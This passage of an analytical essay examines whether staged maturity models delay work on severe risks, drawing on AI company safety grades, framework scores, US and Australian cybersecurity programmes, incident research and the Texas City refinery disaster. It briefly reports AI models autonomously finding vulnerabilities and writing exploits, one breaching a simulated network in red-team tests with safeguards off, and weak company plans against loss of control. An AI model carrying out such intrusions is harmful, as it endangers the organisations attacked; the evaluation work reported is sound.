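| December 2024 | B- / D+ | D+ / D- | C+ / D |
| July 2025 | B- / D | B / F | C+ / D- |
| December 2025 | C+ / D | C- / D | C / D |
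| July 2026 | B- / D+ | C / D+ | C / D |

The index converts letter grades to points, with a B- worth 2.7 and a D+ worth 1.3. On that scale, the average gap for these three companies was 1.1 points in the first edition, 2.1 in the second, and 1.0 in each of the last two. The gap has narrowed since July 2025 but is nearly the same as in the first edition. Anthropic has the same pair of grades in 2026 as in 2024.

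Much of the movement in between probably came from changes to the index. OpenAI's grade for current harms went from D+ to B to C- within a year, which is a lot for one company's conduct to change. Over the same period, the Institute changed the indicators and the panel. For example, the 2026 edition added military use and major incidents to current harms. The existential safety grades have been steadier, and none of the three companies has received a grade above D+.

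A flat grade is more worrying if the danger is growing, because safeguards are then more likely to arrive late, even if nobody has postponed anything. The 2026 report describes an Anthropic system, Mythos, that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance.

### What the grades measure

The two domains measure different things. A company can run a safety benchmark today, see a poor score and improve it in the next model. Nobody has demonstrated a reliable method for controlling a system more capable than its makers, so nobody knows exactly what an A-grade plan would contain. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, and one of them called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". A D may therefore reflect the state of the science as well as a company's effort.

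The grades for current harms may also be too high. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its assessment of this domain relies heavily on benchmarks and probably understates real harm, such as chatbots' effects on users' mental health. Lowering those grades would shrink the gap even if work on severe risks stayed the same.

The index also has a domain called "risk assessment," which covers testing for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and self-replication. All three leading companies received a C+ for it, and for OpenAI and Google DeepMind that is better than their grade for current harms. These two companies are therefore weak in planning for systems they have not yet built, rather than in all work on severe risks.

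Even testing can come late. In one small example, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. If a model's dangers begin with internal use, testing that ends later leaves part of the risky period unprotected. OpenAI was the only company to disclose whether outside testing finished before or after broad internal use.

The Institute's own views may also affect the grades. It campaigns on extreme AI risks and hopes the index will put pressure on companies' reputations. One of the index's indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Institute chose the domains and the reviewers, and several of the reviewers are prominent advocates on these risks. A panel that considered loss of control unlikely might have given higher grades for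 existential safety, or left it out. But the Institute publishes its evidence, so sceptical readers can check whether a company has a plan even if they disagree with the panel about how urgent one is.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused mainly on weakened commitments in its coverage of the 2026 edition. Broken or softened promises differ as evidence from low grades because they show a company changing course.

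### Gaps in companies' written frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks, the published policies on how they will test for and manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot without developing new practices.

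Because these frameworks deal only with catastrophic risks, the scores show which severe risks companies find easiest to plan for. Security measures against model theft scored up to 74%, and safeguards against misuse up to 40%. Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%, and the highest score, OpenAI's, was 30%. Difficulty can explain this difference, but severity can't, since all of these risks are severe. Some of the companies give difficulty as their reason. Cohere leaves out autonomy risks because it considers research on them still immature. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models as exploratory, and so sets no acceptable level of risk for them.

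Cohere also scored highest on prioritising the most severe and probable risks, with a clear process for judging the likelihood and severity of each harm. But such a process offers little protection if a company excludes one of the gravest risks before it starts ranking.

SaferAI also found that several companies had described their lower tiers of safeguards in detail but left the top ones vague. Anthropic set out specific security measures for its second safety level. For the third, it mainly described the results that security should achieve, and it did not define security thresholds for the fourth. OpenAI detailed its security measures for models of "High" capability but not for "Critical" ones. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, detailed its misuse safeguards for its first three levels but not its fourth.

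This comes closer than any other evidence here to showing a staged plan putting off its hardest part. A reasonable defence is that details written years before a dangerous model exists may turn out to be wrong. But engineers cannot start building a safeguard until someone has specified it, so one that takes a long time to build may arrive late.

These scores have limits too. SaferAI judged documents, so a detailed policy would score well even if the company ignored it, and a thin policy would score badly even if the company's internal practices were strong. The criteria reward companies for making a commitment without testing whether it would work. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Some of the documents have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026. The scores also do not fully corroborate the index, because the Future of Life Institute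 used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to prepare the index's domain on safety frameworks.

### Why a gap is not proof of a delay

McKinsey did not publish a comparison between firms that follow a staged maturity model and firms that don't. Its maturity score is no substitute, because McKinsey calculates it for every respondent, including those who have never used such a model to plan their work.

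Evidence on frontier developers can't fill this gap, because their frameworks use staging by hazard. A low grade for OpenAI or Google DeepMind doesn't show what happens when a bank or an electricity operator stages its work by readiness. Frontier developers do have less excuse for neglecting severe risks. A deployer can honestly say that a risk does not apply to it, but the Future of Life Institute pointed out in 2025 that companies expecting to build human-level AI within a decade had no adequate plan for controlling it.

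A better survey would ask when organizations began work on each risk and, if they had not begun, why. Suppose three electricity operators all report autonomous actions as a relevant risk that they are not mitigating. One is waiting until it reaches level 5 of its maturity model. Another wants to start now but cannot find a suitable tool. The third has decided that its AI system will never control a switch. All three would look the same in McKinsey's chart, but staging has delayed the work only at the first.

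## What has staged maturity done in cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity has used staged levels for longer than AI governance has. Governments have spent years telling organisations to move up through security levels, and some publish the results. Most Australian government bodies remain below the level their government set for its core agencies in 2022, and the US has repeatedly delayed the start of its highest level for defence contractors. Basic controls appear to prevent many incidents, but there is much less evidence on whether they prevent the largest ones.

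### Defence contractors in the United States

The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that its contractors protect military information. A contractor's level depends on how sensitive that information is. The table combines the schedule from the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) with the description of the levels from SecurityMetrics, a compliance company.

| Level | Security requirements | Who assesses | Planned start in contracts |
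|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The contractor | November 2025 |
| 2 | 110 | The contractor, or an outside assessor for many contracts | November 2025 (self), November 2026 (outside) |
| 3 | 134 | Government assessors | November 2027 |

Level 3 adds 24 requirements for defending against the most capable attackers. They come from a NIST publication on "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-funded groups such as foreign intelligence services that can stay hidden in a network for months. The Pentagon expected only about 1% of affected firms to need this level, but those firms hold some of its most valuable secrets.

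CMMC stages by both hazard and readiness. The level a contractor needs depends on how sensitive the information is, but a contractor must also pass an outside assessment at level 2 before the government will assess it for level 3. Level 3 also comes last in the rollout schedule, although the Pentagon reserved the right to ask for it earlier in some contracts.

The programme has slipped repeatedly since the Pentagon started it in 2019. In 2020 the Pentagon published a five-level version that was to reach almost all its contracts by October 2025. In November 2021 it halted that rollout and cut the levels to three, having settled the requirements for levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. It expected the new rules to take 9 to 24 months, but they took four years to reach contracts, in November 2025. By then the Pentagon had moved full implementation to November 2028, three years after the original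 date.

In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended phase 2, which would have made outside assessments at level 2 compulsory for many contractors from 10 November. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) attributes this to government research suggesting that the policy would drive many companies out of defence work and be especially costly for small businesses. A task force had 60 days to recommend changes. Over half of the more than 1,100 industry responses the Pentagon received supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported, but phase 2 was still on hold. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information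 officer, argued against loosening the standard.

For level 2, the suspension delays checking more than it delays security. Contractors that handle sensitive information have had to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017, and they still do. Alspach (2026) stressed in *CMMC* that self-assessment also continues. But the checking matters, because the Pentagon created CMMC after finding that many contractors had not done what they had promised. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, described two vendor surveys that suggest the problem persists.

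Level 3 is a clearer case of postponement. Before CMMC, most contractors had no general duty to meet its 24 extra requirements, so each delay to level 3 also delays the duty itself. The Pentagon suspended phase 2 largely because of the cost of level 2 to small firms, a concern that has little to do with espionage against a few large ones. Yet level 3 depends on an outside assessment at level 2, so trouble at the lower level can hold up the higher one. It is unknown how much security has been lost as a result, since a large contractor may have built strong defences without waiting for the rule. Some firms did carry on with level 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, were still pursuing level 2 certification or already had it.

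CMMC's scoring is better designed than its schedule. Each of the 110 requirements is worth one, three or five points, depending on how much damage a failure could do. A contractor with at least 88 points can get a conditional certificate if every requirement it missed is worth only one point, with a narrow exception for encryption. It then has 180 days to meet the missed requirements. Under such a rule, the electricity operator could not make up for a missing failover plan with good work on fairness.

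### Australia's Essential Eight

The Essential Eight is a set of security strategies from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency. It covers software updates, backups, stronger logins and limits on administrators' powers, among other things. Each strategy has four maturity levels, from 0 to 3, based on the kind of attacker each level should withstand. Level 1 is meant to stop opportunists who use widely available tools, level 2 is meant to stop attackers who put more time into a target, and level 3 is meant to stop adaptive attackers who rely less on public tools. ASD warns that even level 3 will not stop an attacker with enough time and money.

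ASD tells organisations to reach the same level across all eight strategies before moving any of them higher. An organisation's overall level is that of its weakest strategy, so one at level 3 on seven strategies and level 1 on the other is at level 1 overall. This scoring rule makes a missing safeguard much harder to hide than it is under the averaging used in many AI maturity models.

Since July 2022, the government has required its roughly 100 core departments and agencies to reach level 2. ASD surveys them every year, along with government companies and other bodies not bound by the rule. The table shows the share at level 2 or higher for years ending 30 June, using ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023), *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) and *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025).

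| Strategy | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | 44% | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | 55% | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Patch operating systems | 47% | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Patch applications | 42% | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| User application hardening | 34% | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Application control | 52% | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | 35% | 40% | 31% | 46% |
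| Multi-factor authentication | 44% | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| **All eight (overall level 2)** | **19%** | **25%** | **15%** | **22%** |

Government bodies' maturity levels rose, fell when ASD tightened the requirements, and then partly recovered. By 2025, level 2 had been mandatory for all eight strategies for three years. On average, 55% of bodies had reached at least that level on any one strategy, but only 22%, or about 40 of the 180 that answered, had done so on all eight.

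In November 2023, ASD stopped accepting weak forms of multi-factor authentication, such as security questions, and asked for methods that resist phishing. An agency could lose a level without changing its login system, so the drop in 2024 does not mean that security got worse. If attackers had already learned to get past the old methods, the 25% in 2023 overstated how many agencies were well protected, and the later figures are more accurate.

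ASD also moved one control, a list of programs that Microsoft recommends blocking, from level 3 down to level 2 because attackers were increasingly misusing legitimate software already on their victims' systems. Moving controls to an earlier level when the danger grows is a sensible way to stop a staged model from postponing urgent work. But agencies then have more to do before they finish level 2, so they will take longer to reach the controls that remain at level 3.

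The Australian record shows some signs of indefinite postponement, since most bodies were below level 2 every year while that level's requirements grew, but it is not conclusive. ASD does not name agencies, so outsiders can't tell whether the same ones remain below level 2 every year. It also does not report how many reach level 3. The government tells its agencies to consider that level if the threat warrants it, but outsiders can't tell whether the agencies most likely to be targeted by foreign spies have done so.

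The weakest-strategy rule can also draw effort away from the strategies that protect most. An agency that raises its controls on administrator accounts to level 3, because a stolen account could be disastrous, gets no higher overall level until the other seven strategies catch up. It would improve its score sooner by working on whichever strategy is furthest behind, even if that one protects less. ASD reduces this problem by recommending a risk-based approach and accepting other controls that give equivalent protection.

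Some of the delay comes from old technology. In 2025, 59% of entities said outdated systems had hampered their work on the Essential Eight, down from 71% the year before. In 2024, the most common reason for keeping such systems was that nobody had made removing them a priority. In 2025, entities mostly blamed a lack of dedicated funding or of a workable replacement. These problems delay difficult work in any organisation, whether or not it uses maturity levels.

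### How far to trust the scores

ASD's levels are based on agencies' own reports, and its specialists assessed only seven agencies in the 2024–25 financial year. Ratings are much higher in another government scheme, which covers protective security more broadly. ASD (2026) reported that 92% of entities were rated "effective" overall in that scheme and 79% in technology security, while 22% were at level 2 of the Essential Eight. The schemes assess different things, so the gap does not prove that anyone exaggerated, but a minister who saw only the 92% figure could easily think the work was nearly finished.

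Outside audits find problems that summaries miss. In 2026, the Australian National Audit Office examined the department that runs Parliament's computer network, which has nearly 5,000 users. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that the department was below the required level on seven of the eight strategies. The auditors judged the department's baseline of essential strategies only partly effective (Gliddon, 2026, *ANAO finds weaknesses in Department of Parliamentary Services’ cybersecurity posture*). One department can't represent the whole government, but this case shows that a public body with an obvious security risk can remain well short of level 2 four years after the requirement began.

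ASD also scans agencies' websites and mail servers from outside. In 2025, the share of servers with effective website encryption fell, mostly because ASD had got better at finding servers without it. A score can therefore fall just because detection has improved. The AI surveys described earlier have no equivalent scans.

### Why NIST's tiers are not maturity levels

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide first published in 2014, has four tiers that closely resemble maturity levels. At tier 1 ("partial"), an organisation deals with risks case by case. At tier 2 ("risk informed"), managers approve practices but may not apply them everywhere. At tier 3 ("repeatable"), the organisation has formal policies and updates them regularly. At tier 4 ("adaptive"), it learns from experience and adjusts to new threats.

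Yet version 1.1 of the framework (2018) stated that the tiers "do not represent maturity levels". NIST meant them to help organisations decide how to manage risk and where to put resources. It encouraged moving to a higher tier when a cost-benefit analysis showed that this would reduce risk at a reasonable cost. It defined success by whether an organisation achieved the security outcomes it had chosen, regardless of its tier. Version 2.0 (2024) added that greater risks or legal mandates could also justify moving up.

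Under this approach, the electricity operator could stay at tier 2 for its office software and go straight to strong protections for the systems that control switches. But the operator does its own cost-benefit analysis, which may leave out most of what a blackout would cost the public.

NIST does not certify organisations or publish their tiers, so there is no annual record comparable to Australia's. Many consultants score their clients from 1 to 4 on the tiers, as if the tiers were maturity levels. NIST's reasoning is sound, but no one has shown that organisations following it start their hardest work sooner.

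### Do more mature organisations have fewer incidents?

Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), reviewed academic studies and industry reports that measured the effects of security controls. Two basic measures were consistently the most effective. The best was attack surface management, which means finding and reducing the systems that outsiders can reach, and the second was fast patching. Multi-factor authentication protected individual accounts well, but uneven rollouts made it less effective across whole organisations. Firms also made fewer insurance claims if they had moved their email to the cloud or avoided certain providers of remote-access software.

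Woods and Seymour concluded that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. They therefore doubted that laws mandating particular controls would reduce risk much. This is a problem for maturity models that rely on yes-or-no statements, because two firms can both report that they use multi-factor authentication even if one has failed to enable it on the account that an attacker will try. The underlying studies measured different outcomes in different samples, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

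*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the broker Marsh McLennan, compares clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Firms that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were about 5.6 times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Firms with multi-factor authentication were 1.4 times less likely to have one, but only if they used it for all remote access and sensitive data. The British government reports 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic security.

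These effects are large, but factors other than the controls probably explain some of them. A company that configures every machine automatically is also likely to have good engineers and an attentive board. Firms that seek a certificate may already have been more careful. Marsh also relied on clients' own answers, and it sells insurance and security advice.

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu and colleagues used data observable from outside an organisation instead of self-reports. They collected 258 features of organisations' networks, such as misconfigured servers and malicious traffic, and used them to predict more than 1,000 reported incidents. Their model correctly predicted about 90% of the incidents and wrongly flagged about 10% of the organisations that had none. Poor basic upkeep is therefore a strong warning sign, but it could be a symptom of general neglect, in which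 case fixing the visible faults would help less than the prediction suggests.

A study of American hospitals is less encouraging. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Using more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It worked better in hospitals resembling "substantive" adopters, which build security into their daily work, than in those more likely to adopt it for appearances. Angst and colleagues inferred each hospital's type from features such as size and age, and did not observe its security work directly.

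Together, the studies give good reason to apply basic controls thoroughly. They provide little evidence about staging, because none compares organisations that moved through the maturity levels in order with similar ones that started with their most serious risk.

### Fewer incidents and smaller disasters

Nearly all of this evidence is based on counts of incidents or claims. For severe risk, the size of the largest incident matters more, and it may not shrink when the number of incidents falls. An electricity operator could cut its security incidents from fifty a year to five and still have one that blacks out a city.

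Losses from cyberattacks are very uneven. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied how many people's personal records each data breach exposed. For large breaches, the chance that one exposes at least *V* records falls in proportion to

*V*^(−*b*), with *b* about 0.7.

A breach ten times as large is then only about five times as rare. When *b* is below 1, the biggest event can account for much of the total, and the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones. A stolen record is very different from a power outage, though. Other researchers have also fitted breach data with less extreme curves, but they still find that a few breaches are far larger than the rest.

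Whether basic controls reduce the size of the largest incident depends on which incidents they prevent. If they prevent the same share of incidents at every size, the largest will typically be smaller too. Under Maillart and Sornette's formula, the typical size of the largest among *N* incidents grows in proportion to *N*^(1/*b*). With *b* = 0.7, halving the number of incidents would divide that size by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. This is an argument for adopting basic controls even when the worst case is the main concern.

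If the controls mostly stop careless or unskilled attackers, small incidents disappear but the risk of the largest one stays the same. A firm could then show an insurer an excellent record for ten years while its exposure to a state-backed attack never changed. Claim counts can't show whether controls also reduce the largest losses. A researcher would have to compare the largest losses at firms with strong and weak controls, and very large losses are so rare that most insurers have few to compare.

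NotPetya shows why the answer may be somewhere in between. The malware spread in June 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, then through companies around the world. It caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate that Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. One of its methods exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, so fast patching would have helped. But it also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others that were fully patched. Limiting administrators' powers, separating networks and keeping backups offline would have reduced the damage, and organisations often find those measures harder than installing updates.

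### Basic controls against AI-assisted attacks

Some of the best recent support for basic security practice comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It added that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC had seen no new weaknesses, only attackers exploiting familiar ones more quickly and cheaply. It responds to incidents across many sectors, so its judgement carries more weight than a vendor's.

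Organisations can also put off basic work. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that month that attackers could now exploit at scale weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A forgotten password key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can now find it in minutes. A firm that neglected such weaknesses to prepare for an exotic attack would have made a bad choice.

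However, the NCSC was describing the attacks it had seen. It noted that current attack tools are easy to detect and that future ones may not be. A week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after the UK's AI Security Institute had tested models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network follows many good security practices, and its designers planted no flaws in it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

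The test favoured the attacker because nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, the Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than intended. The NCSC said the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies, especially those that do not meet its basic standards.

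All three models in the test came out between July and November 2026, and in those roughly four months public models went from never solving the network to always solving it. The share of Australian government bodies at level 2 rose by only seven percentage points in a year. If attackers improve as quickly as the models did and defenders as slowly as those bodies did, an organisation can follow its staged plan and still be less safe at the end of each year.

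The NCSC responded by reordering the basics by exposure. It told organisations to start with systems connected to the internet, take old ones offline if they can't maintain them, and patch within hours any that remain exposed. Its advice turns to the rest of the network only after that. Basic work still comes first, but a company doesn't have to finish one level everywhere before protecting its most exposed systems.

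### What carries over to AI

Basic cybersecurity work also reduces severe risk, which the work at many AI levels does not. A foreign intelligence service will often use an unpatched server or a stolen password if it can, so level 1 work blocks part of the route to a severe attack, even if the organisation never reaches level 3. At the electricity operator, an inventory and good access controls protect the rerouting tool in the same way. Testing the hiring tool for bias is worth doing, but it does nothing to prevent a blackout. The evidence for security basics therefore supports doing AI basics first only when they also reduce the severe risk.

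Security agencies also get constant feedback. ASD revised its requirements in 2022 and 2023 using lessons from real attacks and from tests on live networks. AI deployers have much less to learn from, since few of them report AI incidents. People who write AI maturity models may not discover that a control belongs at level 1 until after a serious failure. Deliberate tests, such as making the rerouting tool fail in a simulator, can provide some of that evidence.

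The cybersecurity record applies most directly to protecting frontier models from theft, which is an ordinary cybersecurity problem with unusually high stakes. RAND's security levels for model weights are ordered by the strength of the attacker, much like the Essential Eight's maturity levels. Loss of control is different, because nobody yet has a list of requirements that would prevent it. Developers have to do research before they can implement controls, and the cybersecurity record gives little idea of how long that research will take.

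Outside verification is likely to cause similar trouble in AI. In the CMMC programme, self-assessment started in November 2025 and continued when the Pentagon suspended the compulsory outside assessments. It was cheaper and did not depend on a supply of qualified assessors. An AI scheme that begins with self-assessment, with audits promised for later, could also get no further than self-assessment, and companies would still have a level to report. If the electricity operator's safeguard needs an independent test, the test date should be tied to the day the tool takes over the switches, whether or not an industry-wide audit programme is ready.

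## Why might easy work crowd out hard work?

Easy work can delay a hard project forever if it always goes first and new easy work arrives as fast as the team can finish it. Busy people also tend to pick easier tasks, and managers can mistake good results on common problems for control of rare ones. The evidence comes from doctors, auditors and an oil refinery, not AI governance teams, so some of it applies here better than the rest.

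### When the long job never reaches the front

In scheduling theory, the study of the order in which a computer, machine or team should do its jobs, one standard rule is to do the shortest job first. This gives the lowest average time until a job is finished. Suppose a team can do 10 units of work a week and has one job of 1 unit and another of 50. If it does the short job first, the two finish after 0.1 and 5.1 weeks, an average of 2.6. If it does the long one first, they finish after 5 and 5.1 weeks, an average of 5.05. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Task Selection and Workload*, call this a common rule that practitioners learn.

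If short jobs keep arriving, each goes ahead of the long job, which may never run. Computer scientists call this starvation or indefinite postponement. Operating-systems textbooks repeat a rumour that when MIT shut down a mainframe in 1973, its staff found a low-priority job from 1967 still waiting to run.

The same can happen to people. Suppose the electricity operator's AI governance team has 10 units of effort a week, and a failover plan for the rerouting tool needs 50. The team also gets routine requests, such as adding new tools to the inventory and reviewing policies.

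| Routine work arriving each week | Rule | Effort left for the project each week | Project finishes | Routine backlog at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Routine work first | 2 | Week 25 | 0 |
| 9 | Routine work first | 1 | Week 50 | 0 |
| 9.5 | Routine work first | 0.5 | Week 100 | 0 |
| 10 | Routine work first | 0 | Never | 0 |
| 10 | A fifth of capacity reserved for the project | 2 | Week 25 | 50 |

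If *a* is the amount of routine work arriving each week and routine work goes first, the project takes

50 / (10 − *a*) weeks.

The project finishes only if *a* is below 10. At 10 or above, routine work fills the team's whole capacity, and the project gets done only if someone sets effort aside for it. The formula leaves out the size of the harm, so a 50-unit plan to prevent a blackout waits exactly as long as a 50-unit redesign of the staff intranet.

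Small increases in routine work delay the hard work most when the team is near capacity. Going from 8 units of routine work to 9 adds 25 weeks to the hard work, and the next half unit adds another 50. A manager who sees the team keeping up with requests might not notice this delay, because the routine backlog is zero in all of the first four rows.

Reserving a fifth of capacity delays other work. By week 25 the team has 50 units of routine work waiting, equal to the effort it put into the project. If requests continue at 10 a week, the backlog never clears, and each new request waits about five weeks. That delay hardly matters for an inventory entry, but it matters a good deal for a check on a hiring tool that is already rejecting applicants.

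Computer scientists' usual remedy for starvation is aging, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits. If each week of waiting subtracted two units from the length used to rank a job, the 50-unit project would overtake new one-unit tasks after 25 weeks. Aging guarantees that the project starts eventually, but it doesn't account for how soon the danger will arrive. If the rerouting tool is due to take over the switches in week 20, the project would start too late.

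A fixed list of basics can delay the project but can't postpone it forever. If the operator had 200 units of policies and inventories to finish first, the project would start 20 weeks late. Staging by readiness postpones it indefinitely only if the lower levels keep producing work. They may well do so, because every new AI tool needs an inventory entry, policies need regular review, and the people who write a model can add requirements, as the Australian Signals Directorate did at level 2 of its Essential Eight. Suppose routine work starts at 8 units a week and grows by 0.1 unit every week. The project then gets a little less effort each week until it gets none from week 21 on, with only 21 of its 50 units done.

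The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that effort is interchangeable, as if the person who updates the inventory could equally well design a failover system. In many companies, different departments do these jobs, and the network engineers don't have to wait for the policy writers. Routine work crowds out the hard project only where both need the same staff or budget, or approval from the same executive. No one appears to have measured how often they overlap in this way in AI governance.

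### Busy people choose easier tasks

People can put short jobs first even without a formal rule. In a working paper, KC and colleagues studied more than 90,000 visits over two years to the emergency department of a large city hospital on the US East Coast. A triage nurse judges how serious each case is, and doctors then choose their next patient from a shared electronic queue. The odds that a doctor would pick an easy case next rose by 18% for each additional patient already in their care.

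In the short run this looked efficient because easy patients left sooner. The advantage shrank as a doctor's load grew, and by the paper's estimates it would have disappeared at about 14 patients, far above the average load of 4.3.

The longer-run results were worse. KC and colleagues split the doctors in half by how strongly they favoured easy cases when busy. The half that favoured them more took 5.6% longer per patient, after adjusting for difficulty, and brought in less revenue per patient. A likely reason is that these doctors got less practice on hard cases. But this compares different doctors, and those who were already slow might prefer easy patients. KC and colleagues also call the measure "somewhat coarse" and note that they studied only one hospital.

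The published version, *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), uses six years of data and reports less favorable results for choosing easier patients, even in the short run. Choosing them seemed to raise the number of patients a doctor treated per shift, but after adjusting for case complexity, it was associated with lower output. Doing easier cases was also associated with slower learning.

Both versions also include laboratory experiments on why people do this, but these experiments deserve much less weight. The working paper attributes the behaviour to the pleasure of finishing a task and finds no support for a sense of progress as an explanation, while the published version attributes it to fatigue and a sense of progress. Francesca Gino, who has denied accusations of falsifying data in other research, ran the laboratory study. According to Many Co-Authors, a website on which Gino's collaborators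 record who handled their data, the other three researchers never had the study's raw files. It also states that Gino did not collect, analyse or review the hospital data.

The hospital study shows that doctors prefer easy cases, but not that hard cases never get treated. A serious case that one doctor passes over stays in the queue for a colleague, whereas the operator may have nobody else to write the failover plan. The effect on learning could apply more directly to the operator. A team that spends three years on inventories will probably be no better at designing a failover system than when it started.

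Auditors are closer to governance staff, because they also work through checklists and judge evidence. Dierynck and Peters (2026), in *Auditor task prioritization*, ran three experiments with more than 350 professional auditors. In two of them, the researchers set the task order, and auditors who did an easier task first generally performed worse than those who began with a difficult one. In the third, auditors chose their own order and tended to start with the easier tasks, especially under heavy time pressure.

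Peters's explanation, in the Wisconsin School of Business's *The Bias That Makes Tough Audit Tasks Even Tougher* (2026), is that auditors are already tired when they reach the hardest judgements. This tiredness passes overnight, so the finding is more relevant to how a team plans its day than to whether it should spend a year on policies first. The experiments also don't show that anyone left the hard task undone.

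An auditor can also finish a hard task without doing it properly. Mocadlo (2016), in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, points out that work on tasks with subjective criteria can meet the letter of the requirement but miss its spirit. The paper predicted that under time pressure auditors would put objective tasks first and do the subjective ones less well. If the operator ticked off failure testing on a maturity questionnaire after one afternoon with the rerouting tool, the item would count as finished with most of the work undone.

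### Why important goals can invite more delay

Workload can't explain every delay, because people also put off important work when they have time for it. Fast Company reports that the idea for the hospital study came from its researchers' habit of preparing routine classes when they should have been writing papers.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001), in *Choice and Procrastination*, modelled a person who chooses among several options and only partly recognises their own lack of self-control. In the model, such a person may procrastinate more over important goals than unimportant ones. They may also pass up a good option because they plan to do a better one, and end up doing neither.

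A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an engineer gives everything after this week half the weight of anything this week, and expects to be more disciplined in future. A safeguard takes *c* units of effort once and then brings a benefit of *v* every week. Building it now costs *c*. Building it next week seems to cost only *c*/2, plus *v*/2 for the week of benefit lost. Waiting therefore looks better whenever

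*c* > *v*.

A simple alarm on the rerouting tool takes 1 unit of effort and brings 2 units of benefit a week. If it were the only option, the engineer would install it today. A full failover system takes 10 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit a week. Its benefits would exceed the effort in under two weeks, but waiting a week looks better because it puts off 10 units of effort and gives up only 6 of benefit. Suppose the engineer can choose only one. The failover system is worth far more over a year, so the engineer skips the alarm and plans to start on the failover system next week. The same calculation leads to another delay the next week, and the tool ends up with neither.

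If little were at stake, the larger system would not be worth planning, so the engineer would just install the alarm. A more important goal justifies a more ambitious plan, which is the kind people put off.

In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (2002), O'Donoghue and Rabin applied the same idea to projects with several stages. A person may put effort into starting such a project and then never finish it, and the risk is greatest when the later stages take more effort than the earlier ones. A maturity model that begins with easy tasks and leaves the hard ones for the end is structured this way. But if Microsoft's researchers are right that the lower levels take more effort than the upper ones, the greater danger is that organisations won't start.

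Both papers are theoretical and describe one person's self-control. A company can set deadlines, and its board can ask whether anyone met them. But a manager who expects to change jobs in two years has a reason other than weak will to discount the future.

### Good injury figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

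The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the causes of the disaster. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, reviewed safety at all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the accident. Both bodies distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many.

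Texas City's personal safety figures were excellent. In July 2004, its managers told a senior BP executive that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that that year's safety performance might again be the best ever. BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, and the site's bonuses rose even though three people had died there in 2004.

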